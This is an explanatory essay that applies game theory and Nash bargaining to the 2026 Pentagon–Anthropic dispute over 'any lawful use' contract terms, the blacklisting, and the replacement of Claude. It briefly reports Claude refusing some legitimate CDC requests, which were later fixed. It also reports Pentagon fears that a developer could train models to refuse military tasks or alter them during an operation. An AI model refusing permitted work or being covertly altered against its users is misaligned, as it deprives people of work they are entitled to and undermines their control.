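# Commitment problems in government dealings with frontier AI developers

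## What is a commitment problem, and what do governments and AI developers bargain over?

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but fails because at least one of them will later have reason to break it. The idea comes from economics and political science, where it has been used to explain failed trades, civil wars and wars between great powers. It also applies to dealings between governments and frontier AI developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments want these models for defence, intelligence and administration, while developers want customers, permits and a predictable legal position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the US Department of Defense's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which had a ceiling of $200 million, as one sign of the government's interest. Anthropic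 and the department (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) have since fallen into dispute over terms.

A commitment problem differs from a misunderstanding. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) stress in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that cooperation can fail even when each side knows everything relevant about the other. Officials and executives may understand each other perfectly and still fail to reach a deal, because they worry about how the other side will behave later, and talking now doesn't change that.

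### Commitment, credibility and the outside option

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that going back is impossible or costly. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. A press statement that a ministry "has no plans" to change a contract is not a commitment in this sense, because the ministry would lose almost nothing by reversing it.

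In strict game-theoretic terms, people believe a commitment because keeping it will be the rational choice when the time comes, a standard Patell and Guest take from the economist Reinhard Selten. They add that people sometimes believe commitments that fail this test. For example, a developer may trust an official whose successor will have no reason to keep the promise. A developer may also make the opposite error and distrust a government that has every reason to keep its word.

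A party's outside option is what it gets if it makes no deal with this counterpart. A developer might rely on ordinary commercial sales, and a government might use another supplier or a system of its own. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a bargain as a choice within a range where every point is better for both sides than "no agreement at all". The outside options set the two ends of that range because neither side would knowingly accept a deal worse than its own outside option.

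Backward induction solves a game by finding the best choice at the last move, taking that choice as given, and then working back one move at a time to the start (Turocy and von Stengel, *Game Theory*, 2003).

### The keep-or-revise game

Suppose a developer first decides whether to serve the government. If it serves, the government then decides whether to keep the agreed terms or revise them in its own favour. The numbers below are invented units of benefit.

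| What happens | Developer gets | Government gets |
|---|---:|---:|
| The developer declines, so there is no deal | 0 | 0 |
| The developer serves and the government keeps the terms | 3 | 3 |
| The developer serves and the government revises the terms | −1 | 5 |

The −1 is the developer's payoff if it pays to adapt its models and then loses the price or the limits on use that made the work worthwhile. The government moves last. Keeping the terms brings it 3 and revising them brings it 5, so it revises. The developer foresees this and declines, since 0 is better than −1. Both sides end with nothing, although a deal worth 3 to each was available. The government would gladly give up the power to revise if that persuaded the developer to accept.

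If the government incurs a penalty for revising the terms, revising brings it 5 minus the penalty. It keeps the terms if that figure is below 3, so any penalty above 2 is enough. With a penalty of 2.5, revising brings 2.5 and keeping the terms brings 3. The government therefore keeps its word and never incurs the penalty, the developer serves, and each side gets 3.

If the government pays the penalty to the developer as compensation, a sum between 1 and 2 also produces a deal, but a worse one. At 1.5, the government still revises (3.5 beats 3), and the developer still serves because its payoff of 0.5 (−1 plus 1.5) is slightly better than its outside option. Together they get 4 instead of 6. A signed contract therefore doesn't prove that either side expects the other to honour it.

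The game is a version of the "trust game" that the economist David Kreps published in 1990. Arce notes in *Taking corporate culture seriously* that players who reason by backward induction forgo the gains from trust in Kreps's game, whereas people in experiments often play differently. One reason may be that they are unsure what the other player will do. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, reviews models that put a probability on good conduct, in which a party trusts when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. In the game above, the developer stands to gain 3 or lose 1, so it serves if it thinks the chance that the government will keep the terms is above one in four. If the possible loss rises from 1 to 9, that chance must be above three in four. A developer can therefore trust a government enough for a small pilot project but not, on the same record, for a contract that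 puts the company's main product at stake.

James also objects that such games end when one party declines to trust, while real parties can monitor, insure or sue. Monitoring is the obvious remedy here, but the less reliable it is, the larger the penalty needed to deter a breach. If the developer has an even chance of discovering a breach, the penalty must exceed 4; with one chance in ten, it must exceed 20. A developer whose model runs on networks it cannot inspect may be close to the second case.

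### Promises and threats, one-sided and mutual

A promise commits a party to do something the other side wants, while a threat commits it to do something the other side fears, which would usually hurt the threatener too. The party has to carry out a promise that works, but not a threat that works. Schelling adds that the recipient of a promise can safely have the power to release the other party from it, but the target of a threat must not have that power, because the target would use it at once.

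The keep-or-revise game can include both promises and threats. "We will keep the terms" is a promise, and a government that honours it gives up the extra 2 it could have taken. Suppose the government instead threatens to exclude the developer from public work if it declines, and that exclusion would make the developer lose 4 and the government lose 1. A developer that believes the threat will serve even if it expects revised terms, since −1 is better than −4. But once the developer has declined, the government gains nothing by excluding it and loses 1, so in this single encounter the threat is empty unless the government has bound itself to carry it out. If the developer does believe the threat, the resulting deal leaves it worse off than if nobody had approached it. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it makes both promises and extortion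 believable.

Commitments can also change the price of a deal that both sides would accept anyway. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller's best reply is to find the third party and pay him to cancel the bet. Any penalty that somebody can waive has this weakness, so the strength of a commitment in a government contract depends partly on who can waive the penalty.

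In the game above, a commitment from the government alone is enough, because only the government moves after the developer has served. Often, though, both sides have a later move, since the government can reinterpret the terms and the developer can alter or withdraw its model. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the terms and 0 if both break them. If only one side breaks them, it gets 5 and the other gets −1. A penalty of 3 on the government alone would make the government keep the terms, but the developer would then break them to get 5 instead of 3. The government foresees this and refuses to sign. Cooperation therefore requires either penalties on both sides or a conditional commitment from one side to keep the terms if and only if the other does. Dafoe and colleagues show that one such commitment can restore cooperation, because the other side then does better by keeping the terms. They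 also note that conditional commitments are much harder to build than unconditional ones. Most of the conditional commitments in use are contracts, which need both parties' consent.

### Raising the cost of breach or removing the option

Every commitment device either makes breaking the commitment worse for the party that made it or removes the option of breaking it. Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes self-imposed costs from restricted discretion, and *Law as Credibility*, by Estella, applies the same distinction to politicians who want voters to believe them. Dafoe and colleagues call the two kinds "soft" and "hard" devices. A general who burns his boats so that his army cannot retreat is using a hard device.

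Contract damages are the clearest example of a soft commitment device. Schelling observed that company law gives corporations a "right" to be sued, which lets them make credible promises, because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. Reputation works in a similar way when breaking a promise would mean losing other deals. Splitting a large exchange into small steps also helps, because it limits what either side can lose at any one time, but if both sides know which step is last, the temptation to break the agreement returns at that step.

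A cost deters a government from breaching an agreement only if the government can avoid that cost by keeping the agreement. If the government spends 2 on a signing ceremony and a new liaison office, it has 1 left from keeping the terms and 3 from revising them, so it still revises. The spending may reveal something about its intentions, but revising still yields 2 more than keeping. If the government instead puts down a deposit of 3 that it recovers only by keeping the terms, keeping yields 3 and revising yields 2, so it keeps them. Patell and Guest discuss this kind of escrow for a different purpose, reassuring rival states that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that the sum in escrow must outweigh the gain from breach at the time breach becomes possible, and that this gain may by then be much larger than anyone expected at the outset. The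 same warning applies to a contract for a technology that is improving fast.

Removing the government's option to revise avoids this problem, because the developer then compares 3 with 0 and serves, however tempting revision would be. But it is hard to find options that anyone can really remove. A developer might train a model to refuse certain tasks, for instance, but Patell and Guest regard reliable refusal as an unsolved technical problem, and outsiders would struggle to verify it. Hard commitment devices also reduce flexibility, which matters more to a state facing emergencies than to most contractors. *The Dilemma of Government Responsiveness* (1988) traces governments' lack of credibility to their capacity to change direction when new pressures arise.

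### What the two sides want

Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, describe broadly what governments and developers can trade. Both served in the Biden White House, and Buchanan advises Anthropic and other companies, so their view is not neutral. They argue that defence and intelligence agencies must buy and use frontier systems and will need hands-on help from the developers' engineers. In return, the state can offer things no other customer can: faster permits for power plants and data centres, visas for foreign researchers, and help against foreign spies who want to steal model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model. They cite Anthropic's estimate that AI in the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028.

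If they are right, both sides have much to gain, as in the middle row of the game. They also concede that developers may be reluctant because they have done very well on their own. In other words, the developers have a strong outside option.

The table below lists only the items that a government and a single developer bargain over, and separates what a signed agreement can settle from what it leaves open.

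| Who wants it | What they want | What signing can settle | What depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Access | Which models, for which offices, at what price | Whether the developer offers its newer models too |
| Government | Reliability | Service standards and notice periods | Whether the developer keeps the service running in a crisis |
| Government | Control of use | The wording of permitted uses | Whether the developer, or the model itself, blocks a use the government thinks it bought |
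| Government | Security | The standards the developer must meet | Whether staff follow them every day |
| Government | Early testing | A right to examine models before release | Whether the developer hands them over in time and acts on the findings |
| Developer | Revenue | Prices and a spending ceiling | How much the government actually orders |
| Developer | Legal certainty | Which rules apply and who hears disputes | Whether the government changes the rules or its reading of them |
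| Developer | Limits on use | A list of forbidden uses | Whether officials respect the list where the developer cannot watch |
| Developer | Freedom from seizure or exclusion | Very little beyond a statement of intent | Whether the government uses its powers against the company |

Price is the easy part of the bargain, but most of the other terms are in the table's right-hand column, and some are hard to observe even afterwards. For such cases, Schelling advises basing the agreement on something visible, even if it is not what the parties care about. For example, an employer who cannot see theft can treat a specified loss of stock as evidence of it. Similarly, a government that wants "reliability" may do better to negotiate a fixed notice period before any change to a model, and a developer that wants its limits respected may do better with audit rights than with a better-worded list of prohibitions.

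When a government seeks control over how it uses an AI system and the developer seeks limits on that use, they are bargaining over the same thing. A usage restriction is a developer's rule, set in a contract or in the model itself, against certain uses of its system. The government may prefer an "any lawful use" term, which lets it use the system for anything the law allows. Because the government has a large role in making and interpreting the law, the set of permitted uses can grow after the contract is signed, even if its wording stays the same.

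A government can leave a policy in force without fully carrying it out. In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum telling agencies to make more use of AI for national security, with safeguards against human rights abuses and domestic surveillance. Buchanan and Collins consider those safeguards essential to the developers' trust. Writing in late 2025, they said that President Trump had not repealed the memorandum, but had made little progress on many of its provisions and had removed some of the senior experts needed to implement it. Trump administration officials might well describe this record differently. Even so, a developer relying on the memorandum would have needed to know whether the government was carrying it out, as well as whether it was still in force.

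## How did the Pentagon and Anthropic fail to agree?

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, in 2024. From the start, the terms for Pentagon work contained both of the restrictions that the company and the department later disagreed over. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order sets out the undisputed facts, many of them from evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut. The court ruled for Anthropic on most of the company's claims, though an appeals court in Washington has since upheld a parallel measure against it.

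### The terms before the dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic and three rival developers, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for the wider federal government, announced that all three branches of government could have Claude for $1 (GSA 2025).

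The Pentagon mostly used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers and supplied through other companies' platforms from March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the usage policy for this work as looser than the commercial one. By January 2026, the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

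Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model. The Pentagon did not treat the prohibitions as a danger at the time. Its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From 4 December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued about the restrictions by email and exchanged draft contract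 language.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a strategy memorandum, which ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. They had 180 days, until early July, to do so, according to *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, an article in the partisan magazine The New American. The article also quotes Hegseth as writing in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In other words, the Pentagon would accept models that did not always behave as intended if it could have them sooner.

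The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that give a different origin for the demand. According to these reports, Anthropic asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, and officials began to fear that the company might disapprove of some uses and try to limit them, so the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Other reports indicate that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. If Anthropic was asking about that operation, its inquiry may have hardened the Pentagon's position, but it cannot have caused the demand, which dates from the previous autumn.

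### From the ultimatum to the orders

By February both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei had published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, and on 12 February he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject. Newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth and other officials. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adopted Heck's description of the meeting, which the government has not disputed. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not claim the models were unsafe or open to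 tampering.

Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and threatened three consequences if it refused:

- The Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security.
- It would stop Anthropic from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency.
- Alternatively, it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies that national defence needs, and compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

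The next day the Pentagon began asking large defence contractors how much they relied on Claude, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). Lawmakers asked the Pentagon to suspend the deadline so that Congress could work out rules with the administration and the industry.

On 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*: "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He added that two of the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. They do not fully contradict each other, since a government can badly need a product and still distrust the company that makes it. That evening Michael accused Amodei on X of having a "God-complex" and of wanting to control the US military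 personally, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

President Trump posted his decision at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, according to the times in the court's order. He directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that already used it. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

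A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was ordering the supply-chain-risk designation. He said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", and that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Neither man invoked the Defense Production Act. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon the same day.

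The formal steps came after the announcements. Michael explained the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. The letter was narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, but did not ban all business between military contractors and the company. The Pentagon relied on two separate statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to work under defence contracts.

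Even then the two sides were still negotiating. On the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei an email, apparently with new contract language attached. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described "productive conversations" over the previous several days about how Anthropic could serve the Pentagon within the two exceptions, and about an orderly handover if that proved impossible. He also apologised for the tone of an internal post, written within hours of the 27 February orders, that had leaked to the press.

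### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that a company should not control military decisions. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that such decisions belonged to the President and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Michael made the same argument in the talks, according to an anonymous source cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. On this view, the law already limits what the armed forces may do and voters can replace the people who command them, while a company's terms of service would add limits that neither voters nor courts had imposed.

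The Pentagon also had its own rules for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service points out that this does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander can judge that the conditions are right, deploy the weapon and let it select its own targets. The directive also sets out how officials approve such weapons. A supplier's ban would override that process, even for a weapon that had passed all the Pentagon's tests.

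A general ban can also require decisions during operations. Suppose a warship uses a model to track incoming drones, and its captain wants to let the system fire faster than a person can approve each shot. Somebody then has to decide whether that would make it a fully autonomous weapon. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get permission for an exception in such cases.

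The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this as an offer by Anthropic to allow exceptions. Michael had called it a claim to "an approval role in the operational decision chain" in his memorandum. Both descriptions fit, because an exception available on request is more flexible than an absolute ban, but officers may have to call a company during a battle to get one.

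Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although the existing contract clearly permitted it. He later traced this to a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. The court found no evidence of whether the executive had doubted the model's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the 27 February orders that Anthropic did not object to that use. But an official planning the next operation might still take the question as a sign that Anthropic could object later.

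### Anthropic's case

Anthropic defended its two exceptions on different grounds. Its argument for the weapons exception was about reliability. Amodei supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and he accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he said today's frontier models were not reliable enough to run them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve their reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

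In an email to Michael on 15 January, he wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not an attempt to second-guess the department about its operations. This is probably the best answer to the charge of meddling, because a company that trains a model may know of failures that a buyer's tests would miss. It is a less persuasive reason for the company to make the final decision, since the Pentagon could listen to the warning, run its own tests and disagree.

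Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) called mass domestic surveillance of Americans "a violation of fundamental rights". A promise to obey the law did not satisfy Amodei because US agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a powerful model could automatically combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, and do so for a whole population. In his view this is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology. He did not object to lawful foreign intelligence or counterintelligence work.

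If some of the surveillance Amodei wanted to rule out is legal, Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to accept a private company's judgement on a question that Congress had left open. Amodei more or less accepted this, but replied that the Pentagon did not have to buy from Anthropic. He called the choice of contractors the department's "prerogative" and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On 5 March he offered to keep providing the models "at nominal cost", with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the change took. A supplier that turns down work and helps its replacement take over has much less power than Hegseth described, provided that a replacement can do the job.

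### How much of the dispute concerned the future?

Very little of the dispute was about what the Pentagon was already doing with Claude. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected "a single government mission". The middle column of the table below lists what had happened by the time the President and Hegseth issued their orders, and the right-hand column lists what neither side could know.

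| Matter in dispute | What had happened | What nobody could yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | No publicly known use of Claude in one | Whether the Pentagon would want such a use, and when the models would be reliable enough |
| Mass domestic surveillance | No mission affected, according to Anthropic | What the law would come to allow, and what agencies would do with data they can already buy |
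| Anthropic's say in operations | An executive questioned one use, and Amodei then said that the company had no objection | Whether Anthropic would object to a later operation |
| Refusals by the model itself | In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it | Whether a later model would refuse a military task |

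Michael's memorandum was largely a prediction. He treated Anthropic's past actions, including its insistence on the restrictions and its statements to the press, as signs of what it might do next. He warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. At the appeals court hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

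The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government has retreated from its claim of a "backdoor". The Pentagon has more reason to worry about the next model. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, and it could train that replacement to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it, but tests cannot cover every situation. In September, the appeals court held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such a change (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

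The government's lawyers told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If that was the Pentagon's real fear, Anthropic could not have removed it by signing. The judge took the argument as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved the company. But in February and early March the Pentagon behaved as if a signature would be enough. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that it could avoid the penalties by accepting the terms, and Michael was still trading drafts on 4 March.

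The judge concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She found no sign that officials distrusted the company before newspapers reported on the talks. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately, and that it would not have kept negotiating if the company's speech had been the problem. Officials may also have distrusted Anthropic but been willing to accept the risk in return for the contract term they wanted.

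Anthropic's objections also concerned the future, because the law behind an "any lawful use" term was unsettled. Congress has not legislated on how the Pentagon uses AI models or how reliable they must be, and Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy. The Secretary can change it, although the law requires him to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain why. Better models would also weaken the case for the weapons exception, although somebody would still have to judge when they were good enough. The case for the surveillance exception would get stronger, because a more capable model can piece together more from the same data.

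In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Anthropic wanted the two exceptions in writing instead. But it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so even with the exceptions in the contract, it would have had to take the department's word that officials were respecting them.

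## How hard is each side to replace?

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Amodei answered that the Pentagon was free to use them. The value of this outside option to the government depended on how good another vendor's model was and how soon it could do the work Claude was already doing.

### The Nash split

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties might share a deal. Each gets its outside option plus half the gain from agreement, which is the deal's total value minus both outside options. The table applies the rule to a deal worth 100.

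| Government's outside option | Developer's outside option | Gain from agreement | Government gets | Developer gets |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 65 | 35 |

When a deal is worth 100 and the developer's outside option is 20, raising the government's outside option from 10 to 50 raises its share from 45 to 65. The developer's share falls by the same 20, because the deal is still worth 100. In general, the government gets (100 + g − d) / 2, where g and d are the outside options of the government and the developer. It gains half a unit for every unit it adds to its own outside option or takes off the developer's. If the developer's outside option stays at 20, neither side gains from a deal once the government's reaches 80.

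Nash's rule picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. In the first row, each side gains 35, so the product is 1,225. Moving another 10 to the government would change the gains to 45 and 25 and lower the product to 1,125.

The rule gives weight to an alternative even if nobody intends to use it, but some bargaining models do not. In models where two equally patient sides exchange offers and either can leave for good, an outside option matters only if it beats what its owner would get by staying. The two sides would split the 100 evenly whether the government's alternative was worth 10 or 50. The split in those models depends more on how well each side manages while the talks continue. A government that can keep using the developer's system during the dispute is better able to wait.

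### Replacement takes time

The value of a replacement model depends on how long the government takes to switch to it. Suppose a contract period lasts 24 months and a rival model is worth 2.5 a month to the government once it is working. A switch that takes 20 months leaves four months of use, worth 10, while a switch that takes four months leaves 20 months of use, worth 50. Each month saved adds 2.5 to the government's outside option and 1.25 to its share of a deal with the original developer, even if it never switches.

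A developer that keeps its system running while the government switches to a replacement gives up some bargaining power. If it provides service for six months of a 20-month switch, and that service is also worth 2.5 a month, the government's outside option rises from 10 to 25. Amodei's offer in March to help with the handover would have had this effect.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, use the term "withdrawal leverage" for the power a supplier has when an institution has built its work around one model and the supplier can suspend, narrow, reprice or delay access to it. They argue that armed forces can reduce this power by designing systems in which state-owned software converts every model's output into a common format and the rules on who must approve an action sit outside the model. Changing supplier would then mean changing one component. Their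 argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much time such a design would save. They also do not settle whether a government should pay for a second supplier in advance as a hedge.

### How long did the Pentagon take to remove Claude?

The Pentagon began from a weak position. In March Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The removal order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, could grant exemptions, and she said she would consider them only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists".

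The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth announced the six-month phase-out, and US forces used Claude in the war. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some military users were delaying the switch and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. Joe Saunders, head of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told the outlet that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

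The Pentagon signed up other suppliers faster than that. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. But signing an agreement doesn't put a model into daily use. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June.

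*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael telling reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" of the work had moved. He said everything on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven Smart System is a Palantir platform that the military uses to organise intelligence and find targets.

On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline. A spokesperson said the same in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. By then, 220 days had passed since Hegseth's announcement, and the Pentagon had missed his late-August target by more than five weeks. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain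 Under FASCSA* gives the deadline as 30 September, in which case the department was at most a few days late.

It is less certain whether the removal is complete. Several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. That could fit Michael's figure of 90% if the remaining 10% included very important work. On 20 November an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," he replied, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This answer is narrower than the unqualified statement in October and doesn't rule out other uses. The Pentagon has probably stopped using Claude for military operations, but the evidence is its own statements about networks that outsiders can't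 inspect.

If the official date is right, the switch took a little over seven months, much less than Saunders's estimate and somewhat more than Hegseth's. In the 24-month example, a seven-month switch gives the government an outside option of 42.5. In February, the two sides could only guess how long the switch would take. With the developer's outside option at 20, a government expecting a six-month switch would claim 62.5 under the Nash rule, and a developer expecting an 18-month switch would claim 52.5. The two claims add up to 115, so an honest disagreement about switching time could have prevented a deal.

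### What did the change cost?

The evidence on how hard replacement is remains anecdotal. One official told Military Times that staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in tools such as Excel. Software developers missed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, although another senior official said they should not have relied on a single product. Maven contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play".

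Opinions of the replacements changed over the year. In March one contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own policy, but the rival models had also had six months to improve. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official attributed this largely to features GenAI.mil lacked, such as building AI agents or connecting the model to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

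A government may be able to replace a developer easily for summarising documents but hardly at all for cyber defence. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Anthropic's Mythos models throughout the dispute. In May, Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment" because it can find and patch weaknesses in software.

The Pentagon has now done most of the work of switching. If it negotiates with Anthropic again, it can fall back on models that already work on its networks, so Anthropic could charge only for what Claude does better than those models. Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer can change from month to month.

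### Can a government take what it cannot buy?

A government that finds a developer hard to replace may consider forcing it to cooperate. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act might have worked for the existing model, since Anthropic could not technically enforce its two exceptions. To be sure of getting later models, the government would need leverage over the people who train them, and it might try to gain that by taking over the company.

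*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains that the US Constitution lets the government take almost any private property, including company shares, if it pays "just compensation". In Porcaro's simplest example, a company has 100 million shares trading at $2, and the government gets full control for $200 million. Anthropic was then seeking a stock market valuation of $1.4 trillion, but Porcaro thinks the government might be able to pay far less.

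A new owner of the shares would get the model weights, the computing contracts and the right to appoint managers, but not the researchers' effort. Researchers can resign, or stay and do the minimum. Much of what they know is tacit, learned by practice and never written down, such as how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. The owner can't easily order them to share it, because it can't tell what they are holding back. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's prospectus. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, that is about $264 million per employee.

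Suppose existing models provide 30 of the 100 in the Nash example and the staff's future work provides the other 70. The government seizes the company and pays the owners 20, the same as their outside option. If the staff work as before, the government is left with 80, more than it gets in any row of the table. If they deliver half as much, it is left with 45, the same as it would get by agreement with an outside option of 10. A government with an outside option of 50 gets 65 by agreement, and the staff would have to deliver nearly four-fifths of their usual work for seizure to match that. Seizure is therefore most tempting to a government with a poor outside option.

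The power to seize can also improve the government's terms in a voluntary deal. If seizure would bring the government 45, its outside option rises from 10 to 45. Its share under a voluntary deal then rises from 45 to 62.5, provided the developer believes the government would go through with the seizure.

We can only guess how much effort the staff would withhold. Some might work willingly for a government owner, especially in an emergency or for enough money. Their effort may also come to matter less, because a government needs the researchers' consent less if a seized model can do more of the future work by itself. Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

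### Why rivals weaken a refusal

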